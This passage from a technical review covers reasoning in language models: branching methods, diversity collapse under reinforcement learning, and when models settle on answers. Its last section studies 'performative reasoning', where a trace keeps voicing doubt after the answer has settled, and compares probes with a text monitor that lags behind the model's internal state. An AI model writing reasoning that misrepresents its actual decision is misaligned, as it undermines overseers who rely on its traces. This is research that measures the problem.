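- **Copied habits.** The CountDown model imitated the search it had learned from, which solved only 57% of the puzzles. The model that saw only solutions found more efficient routes and solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts.
- **Needless writing.** The records spelled out every step. When the researchers left out one intermediate step, so that the model had to work it out silently, the long search did about as well as separate attempts.
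- **Depth.** A CountDown solution takes three moves, but a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. Joining two CountDown puzzles end to end shrank the advantage of separate attempts and sometimes reversed it. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells reduced the long search's lead for the larger of two models, with no clear effect for the smaller.

Depth probably matters because a separate attempt has to get every step right from the beginning, whereas a model that backtracks can keep the steps that are still sound.

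After reinforcement learning, the model that searched in its trace solved nearly 70% of the CountDown puzzles, far more than the search procedure it had copied. The other model became much better at single attempts but gained little from further ones, a case of diversity collapse. So the long search was weak partly because the model was imitating a fixed procedure, which reasoning models trained with RLVR do not have to follow.

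The experiments used tiny models on two puzzles, and the comparison gave separate attempts a perfect checker. When Qin and colleagues replaced the checker with a majority vote on CountDown, accuracy fell to about that of a single attempt. The CountDown result is therefore not a reason to prefer separate attempts on questions where no program can recognise the right answer, such as a patient's diagnosis.

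### Models trained to branch

Some models learn to branch within one response. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to emit a marker when it reaches a difficult step, write two or more separate paths, summarise them and carry on. The model decides when to branch, and no outside program discards a path.

The model first had to learn the format. The researchers prompted a stronger model for examples, and it produced valid ones for 83.7% of easy GSM8K problems but for none of a harder set. They therefore taught the format on easy problems and used reinforcement learning on the harder ones.

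Zheng and colleagues alternated between two rewards because rewarding only correct answers did little to encourage branching, while rewarding branching led the model to branch where that didn't help. Eight of every ten training steps rewarded only accuracy. The other two gave 1.2 for a correct answer with at least one parallel block, 1.0 for a correct answer without one, and −1 for anything else. The table shows the results for a version in which the paths have no access to one another.

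| Reward | Responses that branch | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 13.6% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| Branching | 80.3% | 17.7% | 15.2% | 59.4% | 81.7% |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 19.0% | 16.3% | 67.5% | 84.5% |

Alternating the rewards made branching more than four times as common as it was under the accuracy reward alone, but average accuracy over the four sets was slightly lower, at 46.8% compared with 47.1%. The best version of Parallel-R1, which lets later paths read earlier ones, averaged 48.9%, compared with 45.1% for ordinary RLVR.

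During training, parallel blocks moved steadily towards the end of the response. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploration to verification, in which the model at first branched to look for a solution and later worked out an answer along a single path, then branched to check it. They suggest that early branching becomes a risk once the model is good enough to find the answer directly, because a bad path can mislead it and lose it the reward. Their evidence is the position of the blocks and two sample responses, so this reading is plausible but not established.

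If this interpretation is right, the model learned in training to commit to an answer before branching. A late branch can still catch an error, but the answer it explores is no longer an equal rival to the first.

Branching may also help during training even if the model later stops doing it. In another experiment, the researchers used the alternating reward for 200 steps and then rewarded only accuracy. Branching declined, but accuracy on AIME 2025 rose to a peak of 25.6%, well above ordinary RLVR. Because this is the peak of a curve measured on only 30 problems, it probably overstates the method's benefit.

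### Branches that paraphrase one another

Two paths in a parallel block may differ only in wording. In *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (October 2026) examined 1,156 two-path parallel blocks from their own reproduction of Parallel-R1. They used GPT-5-mini to compare the paths in each block on approach, structure, technique, style and overall strategy. It gave 61.8% of the pairs a similarity score of 0.9 or more.

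This can happen because the reward depends only on the final answer and the same model generates both paths. Training makes the most reliable line of reasoning more probable everywhere, including in both paths of a block. Qian and colleagues don't claim that collapse is inevitable, and their figure comes from one model and one automated judge.

Their remedy, Diverse Parallel Thinking (DPT), adds a small reward for paths that begin differently. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.2 for a valid parallel block, and up to 0.1 for the share of path pairs whose first tokens differ. The last two rewards apply in only two of every ten training steps. The idea is that the opening of a path influences everything after it, so a different first token can lead to a different argument.

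The researchers acknowledge that a first token is a very crude measure of strategy, because "First" and "Consider" can introduce the same argument. Using it still worked better than rewarding low word overlap between whole paths. GPT-5-mini rated DPT's paths as more varied in approach and strategy as well as style. The table shows pass@k on AIME 2025 for three versions of Qwen3-4B.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
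|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR, no branching | 16.0% | 33.3% | 48.3% | 56.0% |
| Parallel-R1 | 18.3% | 38.5% | 47.9% | 50.9% |
| DPT | 18.5% | 40.2% | 49.2% | 57.0% |

All three methods used about 1,600 to 1,800 tokens per problem, so this is also a newer comparison of branching with separate samples at similar token counts. Parallel-R1 led ordinary RLVR at up to 16 attempts but fell behind at 64, as one would expect if its branches kept repeating one another. DPT removed that deficit, but it led ordinary RLVR by only one point at 256 attempts, on a set where each problem is worth 3.3 points. Increasing the number of paths from two to four lowered pass@1 on all three competition sets tested.

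### When a branch holds a real rival

GPT-5-mini compared the methods in the two paths, not their answers. Qian and colleagues illustrate the benefit of DPT with the problem of counting the complex numbers that satisfy an equation. One of DPT's paths is algebraic and the other geometric, but both reach the same intermediate result, and the model correctly answers 7. Parallel-R1 makes an algebra mistake before it branches, repeats it in both paths, states in its summary that all paths agree, and answers 8. Neither model has rival answers in its branches.

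The example shows that a fork has to come before the step that decides the answer. If a trace has already misread the patient's urine test, a branch about appendicitis and a branch about the stone will both start from that error. Parallel-R1's blocks drift towards the end of the response, which makes this problem more likely, whereas DATPO forks where the model is uncertain.

The branches also have to differ. Suppose each of two independent branches pursues one diagnosis, with the usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The stone has probability 0.3, so the chance that at least one branch considers it is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. If training raises the probability of appendicitis to 0.9 and leaves the stone with 0.07, that chance drops to 0.14. More branches from the same model then mostly repeat the appendicitis diagnosis.

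Preventing the paths from reading one another doesn't solve this, and the evidence on whether it helps is mixed. Isolation was associated with lower accuracy in the original Parallel-R1 experiments and higher accuracy in DPT. It stops one path from copying another's mistake, but it also stops a path from deliberately trying something different from the others. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 list its moves for the Game of 24 one after another in the same text to avoid duplicates.

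Finally, the model has to keep a rival hypothesis until there is evidence against it. An exact checker makes that easy, and the variety of hypotheses then becomes the limit. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, had DeepSeek V3.2 propose rules for puzzles about coloured grids, write each rule as a program and test it on the worked examples. With two submissions per puzzle, the system solved 57.5%. Its method of choosing among candidates already achieved about 95% of the score those candidates allowed, so better selection could add little. When the researchers let the model start a fresh exploration after its rules had failed, the score rose to 67.25%, at two and a half times the cost.

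No program can check a diagnosis in this way while the patient is waiting. The closest equivalent is the urine test, so a system that branches over diagnoses should keep the kidney stone branch open until the result comes back, even if its evaluator scores appendicitis higher.

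## How reinforcement learning narrows the answers a model considers

A system can keep considering a kidney stone only if the model still sometimes proposes it. Voting, tree search and long traces all select from what a model produces, and reinforcement learning changes what it produces. RLVR usually makes a model right more often, but it also tends to concentrate the model's output on fewer methods and answers, an effect researchers call diversity collapse.

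### Why the reward favours the most common method

Suppose that on one problem a model uses correct method A with probability 0.5 and correct method B with probability 0.3, and makes an error with probability 0.2. A correct solution earns 1 and an error earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. Suppose also that each outcome has its own raw score, or logit, which softmax turns into a probability. The policy gradient, which is the direction in which training moves each logit, is then

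gᵢ = pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward.

- Method A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.10
- Method B: 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.06
- Error: 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16

Both methods beat the average by 0.2, but the model uses A more often, so training reinforces A more often and raises its probability faster than B's. B's probability also rises a little at first, as probability shifts from the error to both methods, but later it falls. If training follows this gradient in small steps until the error's probability is 0.01, A ends at about 0.78 and B at about 0.21, even though B never gave a wrong answer.

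Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a model earns the maximum reward whether it always uses A or splits evenly between A and B. But sampling favors whichever method is already more likely. The expected change in the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, so the gap grows faster as it widens. Even two equally likely methods don't stay equal, because one will appear more often in some batch by chance. The researchers simulated this with three equally likely correct outputs and GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, and the model settled arbitrarily on one of the three.

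A method can also become too rare to recover. With 16 attempts per question, a method with probability 0.3 almost always appears, but one with probability 0.01 appears in only 15% of sets of 16 attempts. In the other 85%, it gets no credit, and crediting other methods lowers its probability.

In a real network all methods share the same weights, so training on one could strengthen another. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, tested this on correct solutions to MATH-500 problems from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They estimated how much a training step on one solution would change the probability of another. Solutions reinforced each other much more when they used the same method. Those that used different methods had weak or negative effects on each other. Methods therefore seem to compete roughly as A and B do in the example.

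Huang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on step size and solution length, GRPO and two related algorithms put nearly all the probability on a single strategy. In their experiments on Qwen and Phi models, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly under all five training recipes, including two that penalized moving away from the original model's probabilities. A developer would discard a run that failed this way, so the gradual narrowing matters more for models in use.

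### Rival answers can lose more than rival methods

Methods A and B were both right, whereas rival diagnoses are right for different patients. Suppose that training includes many patients who look identical to the model. Half have appendicitis, 30% have a kidney stone and 20% have the third cause, and the model names the three at those rates. The average reward for each diagnosis is then how often it is right, and the overall average is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The same formula gives:

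- Appendicitis: 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.38) = +0.060
- Kidney stone: 0.3 × (0.3 − 0.38) = −0.024
- Third cause: 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.38) = −0.036

The model becomes less likely to answer "stone" from the start, even though a stone is the right diagnosis for three patients in ten. A model that always answers "appendicitis" gets an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.38 if it names each condition as often as it occurs. On questions that remain uncertain after reasoning, a reward for one correct answer favours giving the same answer every time. The reward doesn't penalise a trace that discusses the stone before answering "appendicitis", so the stone can still appear in the trace after it has disappeared from the final answers.

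### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute about whether RLVR gives models new abilities with their paper *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models trained with RLVR to their base models, the same models before that training. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt (pass@1), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points.

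In a hypothetical example, a base model solves an easy problem with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.48, while average pass@256 falls from above 0.99 to 0.61.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern on individual problems. After RLVR, a 7B model had more problems that it solved on almost every attempt, but also more that it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems the trained model could. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample without adding new ones. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its traces) clearly beat its base model however many attempts they were given.

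The researchers also tested two simpler explanations for the gap. One was that the base models reached rare right answers by luck, so they read the traces. Of 25 GSM8K questions that the base model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct line of reasoning. The other was that the trained models sampled less randomly, but raising a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's did not close the gap.

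Pass@k falls when the favoured method fails on a problem that a rarer method would have solved. The example of methods A and B can't explain the fall on its own, because both methods solve that problem, and the model still solves it if A displaces B.

### Where the lost answers were

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) traced the losses to problems that the base model only rarely solved. On these "boundary" problems, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) was 40% or more. After GRPO training, pass@256 on these problems fell by an average of 39 percentage points across three runs.

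Zhou attributes this to a lack of evidence during training. If the model has a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. All eight attempts in such a group get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no gradient. Meanwhile, training on easier problems changes the shared weights, and the model can stop producing the rare answer before any reward has strengthened it.

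Over the whole test set, pass@256 fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%, while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. An average can therefore hide large losses on one kind of problem. But the paper's counts are hard to reconcile, since it reports 654 lost boundary problems and only 201 lost problems in total. The 39-point loss is better evidence of which problems are vulnerable than of how many answers a typical model loses.

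When Zhou replaced the reward on risky problems with a penalty for departing from the base model, the boundary losses disappeared and pass@1 rose from 25.1% to 29.0%. This supports the diagnosis, though the experiments cover only one model family.

### The overtraining account

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, agree that RLVR lowers pass@k, but they deny that this shows a lack of new reasoning ability. They blame continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, and that is its true success rate, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often.

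One success in eight is only a rough guide, so the argument holds for most problems with a success but not all. A problem with a true success rate of 0.005 still produces at least one success in about 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is 0.72, which leaves room to improve.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In a control run by Zhou, stopping training at step 300 instead of step 1,000 gave the same pass@1 but reduced the boundary loss from 39 points to 16. Long training therefore explains much of the loss but probably not all of it.

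During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. The gains may not be new abilities, because a base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

The researchers also varied which problems the model learned from. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes. A problem normally provides no training signal in GRPO when every attempt fails, but here each wrong attempt had a reward of −1, so training pushed the model away from the wrong answers it kept giving.

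Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much a higher success rate would improve pass@k. For a success rate p, this weight is k(1 − p)^(k−1). The method averages it over the values of p that fit the observed successes. With eight attempts and k = 256, problems with no successes get 97% of the weight. The main experiments used k = 16, which reduces that share to two thirds. The method ignores problems whose weight is very small.

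The table shows pass@1 and pass@256, in per cent. For all three trained versions, training gave less weight to rewarding right answers than to penalising wrong ones.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
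| Stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| 20 epochs with gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Gating kept most of the gain in pass@1 without the loss in pass@256, so RLVR doesn't have to cause that loss. The evidence that training enabled the model to solve problems its base couldn't is weaker. On the first three sets, pass@256 with gating was within half a point of the base model's, and the ten-point gain on AIME 2025 is three problems out of 30. Yue and colleagues were right that standard training lost solutions, but it could also have found some new ones and still shown a net loss.

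### What changes at each step of the reasoning

Pass@k shows whether right answers still turn up, but it doesn't show how many ways of reasoning a model has. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, examined the choices a model makes partway through a solution. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME questions from several leading models and built a tree for each question:

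1. A language model splits every solution into reasoning steps.
2. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, judges which steps are equivalent, and a program merges those into one node.
3. Where solutions diverge after a shared node, the tree branches, and each branch begins with a different next step.

A node therefore holds several wordings of one step, while its branches hold different steps. The researchers audited 100 of the model's judgements and found five errors.

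They then measured how strongly a model prefers one of two continuations from the same point. They averaged the log-probability of the tokens in each continuation, exponentiated the averages, and rescaled the results so that they added up to one. For the resulting shares p and q, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − q ln q

H is 0.69 if the model has no preference and approaches 0 as the preference grows. If the typical token probabilities are 0.6 in one continuation and 0.3 in the other, the shares are two thirds and one third, and H is 0.64. If the 0.3 falls to 0.1, H is 0.41.

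Saha and colleagues compared models trained with RLVR against distilled models. Entropy between different next steps was lower after RLVR in all four model families. In three of the four, this drop was larger than the drop in entropy between different wordings of the same step, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for Qwen3-8B. More consistent phrasing therefore can't account for all of the narrowing.

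This measure covers only two prepared continuations at a time, so the researchers also sampled 128 new ones at each of 200 points. For Qwen3-8B, RLVR raised the share of the most common next step by 3 percentage points and reduced the number of distinct next steps by about two. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose by 7 points and the number fell by eight. These changes are modest at any one point, but a long trace has many such points. Both comparisons are between a distilled model and the same model after RLVR, so they are better evidence of RLVR's effect than comparisons between separately trained models.

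The same training also improved the reasoning in other ways. The researchers used mazes, where a program can check every move, to compare a version of Qwen3-8B trained only to imitate example solutions with one also trained with RLVR. The table shows the share of 500 mazes each version solved.

| Condition | Imitation only | With RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of moves | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
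| Shortest path blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

RLVR taught the model to avoid walls, which nearly doubled its success. When software blocked illegal moves for both versions, that advantage disappeared and the version without RLVR did much better, probably because it tried a wider range of legal routes.

The trained model was also better at leaving a bad route. At dead ends, the average probability that Qwen3-8B turned back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. When Saha and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step from another problem into mathematical reasoning, models with RLVR more often recovered and reached the right answer. A model that considers fewer options at each fork may therefore still reach a rival answer by backing out of a failed branch. But it has to notice the failure, which is much harder with a mistaken diagnosis than with a dead end.

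### Why entropy is a poor measure of useful diversity

Many researchers monitor diversity by the entropy of a model's tokens or whole outputs. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *The Illusion of Diversity* that entropy counts variety among errors as well as among correct solutions. In the example with methods A and B, the entropy of the three outcomes is 1.03. If the single error splits into ten different errors with probability 0.02 each, entropy rises to 1.49, although the model has no new way to solve the problem.

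Their alternative, effective entropy, includes only correct outputs:

H_eff = −Σ r(y) · π(y) · ln π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability of output y, and r(y) is 1 if y is correct and 0 otherwise. In the example, the measure stays at 0.71 however the errors are divided. It also depends on how often the model is right, so it isn't a pure measure of diversity, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore counted strategies directly. They took 441 MATH-500 problems that two versions of a 7B model had each solved at least eight times in 32 attempts, and compared eight correct traces per problem from each version. Using equal numbers kept the more accurate version from having more chances to show different strategies. After ordinary GRPO, the eight traces contained 2.31 strategies on average, and the most common one accounted for 68% of them. After training that also rewarded effective entropy,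 the average was 2.68 strategies. The comparison doesn't include the model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how many strategies GRPO removed.

Rewarding ordinary entropy can even reduce the variety of correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that didn't appear in the model's other correct solutions to the same problem. That share averaged 0.182 after plain GRPO and 0.154 when training also rewarded entropy. Later work has proposed objectives aimed specifically at correct solutions.

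### Wording, methods and answers

The narrowing affects wording as well as methods. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and a variant called DAPO, sampling 32 solutions to each of 300 training problems during training. The solutions became more alike as training went on, as measured by vocabulary, meaning and whether they agreed with or contradicted one another. Repeated fragments of algebra increased faster than stock phrases such as "To solve this problem".

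Even so, the solutions did not all converge on one method. Zhang and colleagues grouped solutions by their shared fragments of algebra, and most training problems still had two to four groups. That is fewer than before, but more than the single strategy Huang and colleagues predict. Solutions narrowed more on training problems, where 45% ended with at most two groups, than on new problems, where 22% did. Shared fragments are an imperfect sign of a shared method, because two different arguments can contain the same equation.

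The direct evidence therefore shows that RLVR reduces the number of methods a model uses but usually leaves more than one. The evidence on answers is less direct. A fall in pass@k means that some correct answers have become too rare to find, and Althoubi's collision index suggests that reasoning also concentrates the wrong ones. None of these experiments tracked a rival answer inside a trace to see whether training made the model stop considering it. Counting methods would not show this, because a model could lose half its methods of checking for a kidney stone and still mention the stone in every trace, or keep all its methods and always use them to confirm appendicitis.

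### How far results on small models reach

All of these experiments used open models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and nearly all used mathematics problems with one checkable answer. The basic mechanism should apply at any size because it depends on the reward and on sampling, but how much a model loses may depend on its size and capability.

*ReSI-Math* (2026) reports that smaller models have more problems near the edge of what they can solve, which is where Zhou found the losses. A larger model might lose less on the same test. The problems it rarely solves would be harder, so a test that is too easy would not show whether it had lost the ability to solve them. Training can also affect small models erratically. In one run described in *ReSI-Math*, training a 4B model on a single problem cut its successes on that problem from 10 in 16 attempts to none.

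*LUMOS* (2026) compared RLVR with training on example solutions and found that RLVR's advantage was much smaller at 32B than at 7B. The paper interprets this to mean that RLVR builds reasoning ability in smaller models but mainly makes sampling more efficient in larger ones. If so, Yue and colleagues' conclusion would describe larger models better than smaller ones. But two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

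Testing this on the leading commercial models would require versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Saha and colleagues note that the major developers don't release those intermediate versions, so outside researchers can measure how varied a finished model's answers are but not how much variety the training removed.

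## When models settle on an answer, and whether later doubts are real

A model may keep mentioning a rival diagnosis, such as a kidney stone, when it can no longer choose it. Researchers call it performative reasoning when a model keeps writing as if it were undecided after its answer has settled. Estimates of how common this is vary widely, partly because researchers use different tests of when an answer settles.

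### Three tests of whether a rival is open

The easiest way to test whether the stone diagnosis is still open after, say, the fifth sentence of the trace about the patient is to cut the trace there and make the model answer. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, checked this method on complete traces, where the forced answer matched the model's own answer at least 98.3% of the time. When they swapped in reasoning from another question, accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points, so forced answers depend on the trace's content. But they caution that a forced answer shows which answer is available at the cut, not when the model settled on it.

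A second test uses a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's activations. Running a trained probe takes little compute and doesn't interrupt the model, but if the probe fails, the classifier may be too weak. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of probe on DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, a probe that read one token's activations predicted the model's answer 32% of the time, close to chance. A probe that combined activations from the whole text so far predicted it 88% of the time.

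The third test is to resample, letting the model continue many times from the same cut and counting the final answers. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) defines the quantity that this estimates. In the notation used earlier, with z₁…z_k for the trace up to the cut and z′ for a possible continuation, it is

p_k(a) = Σ π(z′ | x, z₁…z_k) · π(a | x, z₁…z_k, z′)

This is the probability of answer a, summed over every way the trace could continue. The stone is open if its p_k is well above zero. Resampling therefore tests openness directly, but it requires many full continuations and can miss an unlikely rival. A rival with a 10% chance appears in none of 16 continuations about 19% of the time.

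Forced answers and resampling can disagree in either direction. If a model has to multiply 37 by 48, its forced answer at the start may be wrong, yet nearly every continuation will end with 1,776. The model reaches the answer late, even though it was never likely to settle on a different one. The opposite happened in the patient's case, where the forced answer stayed the same while a rival answer was still possible.

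| | Continuations agree | Continuations differ |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer matches the trace's final answer | Settled | A rival is still open |
| Forced answer doesn't match it yet | Not worked out yet, but no rival is open | Undecided |

### A jump in a single sentence

Scalena and colleagues forced an answer after every sentence in traces from three open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. The questions came from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles.

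Confidence rarely rose gradually. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, it was mostly near its level either without reasoning or after the full trace. The largest rise between two consecutive sentences was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. In every trace they analysed, confidence stayed above the halfway mark from that sentence on, so the boundary is close to the commitment point defined earlier.

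The point at which the answer stabilised depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after only 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, so between about a third and seven eighths of the text came afterwards.

These figures describe a selected set of traces. The researchers dropped three kinds:

- traces for questions that the model already answered correctly with no reasoning;
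- traces in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5;
- traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 can, because the method measured confidence from the first token.

The first rule removes the easiest questions, where models probably settle soonest. The second guarantees that the probability of the correct answer rises sharply over the trace, though not that it does so in one sentence. As written, the second rule also removes nearly every trace that ended in a wrong answer, since the correct answer must end with a probability of at least 0.5. The study therefore provides little evidence about models that settle early on a mistake, which is what the lock-in model describes and what advocates of open traces worry about most.

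### What the text after the boundary does

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text matters by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces by up to five and then forcing an answer. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

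Errors before the boundary did far more damage than errors after it, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers changed text before the boundary, they also cut off everything after it, so no later check could repair the damage. When they changed text after the boundary, the original reasoning stayed intact in the context. The later text still has some effect, since 28% of answers changed when half the numbers in it were wrong.

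Sentences opening with hedging words such as "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common after the boundary as before it, and none of these words became consistently more or less common across the three models. Readers therefore can't use these words to tell whether a model is still choosing an answer, and their frequency is a poor reason to call a trace open-minded.

Before the boundary, some traces had what Scalena and colleagues call mid-guesses, which are confident forced answers that the model later dropped. They treat these as hypotheses that the model considered and revised. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, mid-guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Traces with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens compared with 306).

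Some mid-guesses may instead be partial results. In one Gemma 4 example, the intermediate guess was 21 and the final answer was 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, so 21 looks like one term of the sum rather than a rival total. Different traces for the same MATH-500 problem also shared most of their mid-guesses, at similar points. That would happen if the model kept arriving at the same wrong answers, but also if every solution computed the same quantities along the way. Multiple-choice questions avoid this ambiguity because every forced answer is one of the options.

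### Easy questions, hard questions and a text monitor

Boppana and colleagues measured how far the text lags behind the model's internal state in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, using MMLU and the harder GPQA Diamond. At each point in a trace, they compared the probe and the forced answer with a text monitor. The monitor was a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the trace so far and predicted which option the first model would choose.

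On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer often revealed the final choice from the start, while the monitor identified it only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved together. The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace, with a value near zero meaning that both rose at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
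|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is almost total for DeepSeek-R1. It is weaker for gpt-oss-120b, whose value on GPQA is still more than half its value on MMLU.

The monitor's instructions probably inflate the gap on MMLU, because they required it to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option, and not to solve the question itself. A less cautious monitor might have guessed the answer sooner. The probes were trained only on MMLU, so they may have missed some early answers on GPQA. But the forced answers showed the same contrast without any training, so a weak probe probably doesn't explain all of it.

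Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, a probe could read the full DeepSeek-R1's answer early in the trace. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. One model may have to reason through a question that another answers from memory.

### Do second thoughts reflect real shifts?

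Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini label three kinds of turning point in the traces: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then grouped DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses by the probe's confidence in the final answer. In 215 of 522 responses, that confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

Turning points made up 2.0% of the steps in these confident responses and 4.5% in the others. Backtracking alone was about three times as common in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the overall rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. Turning points are a sign of real uncertainty, though not a reliable one. The rates imply that about one in seven of DeepSeek-R1's turning points came from responses in which the probe showed no large shift in belief, although the paper's abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with such shifts. The less confident responses probably also came from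 harder questions, which could produce both more uncertainty and more backtracking.

The researchers then checked whether individual turning points coincide with shifts of at least 20% in the probe's confidence, within ten-step windows. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as in windows without one, but this relationship did not hold on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, turning points seemed to come before the shifts, so writing down a doubt may sometimes have caused the change. The patterns also varied with the window and the threshold. A response with many second thoughts therefore probably involved some real uncertainty, but a single "wait" doesn't show that the model's preference has just changed.

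Two MMLU responses illustrate the difference. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence was over 90% from the first step, yet the model went through all four options three times in its trace. On a question about Python 3, the probe's confidence reached 90% for an answer based on Python 2 syntax. At step 38, the model considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

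### What a probe may be reading

A probe can also pick up the words a model is about to write rather than the answer it has settled on. When the model is about to write "a kidney stone would also explain the pain", its activations have to contain whatever it needs to write "kidney stone". Detecting "kidney stone" at that point therefore doesn't show that the model favours that diagnosis.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained two versions of a probe on the same positions, just before a trace named a wrong candidate. On synthetic reasoning problems with Qwen3.5-4B, the version trained to predict the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), while the version trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). The final answer became easy to decode only just before the model wrote it.

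The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, with thinking mode on and a probe that took in the whole trace so far. The final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all changed, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. But this second setting closely resembles that of Boppana and colleagues, which makes it less likely that their probes were merely detecting upcoming words.

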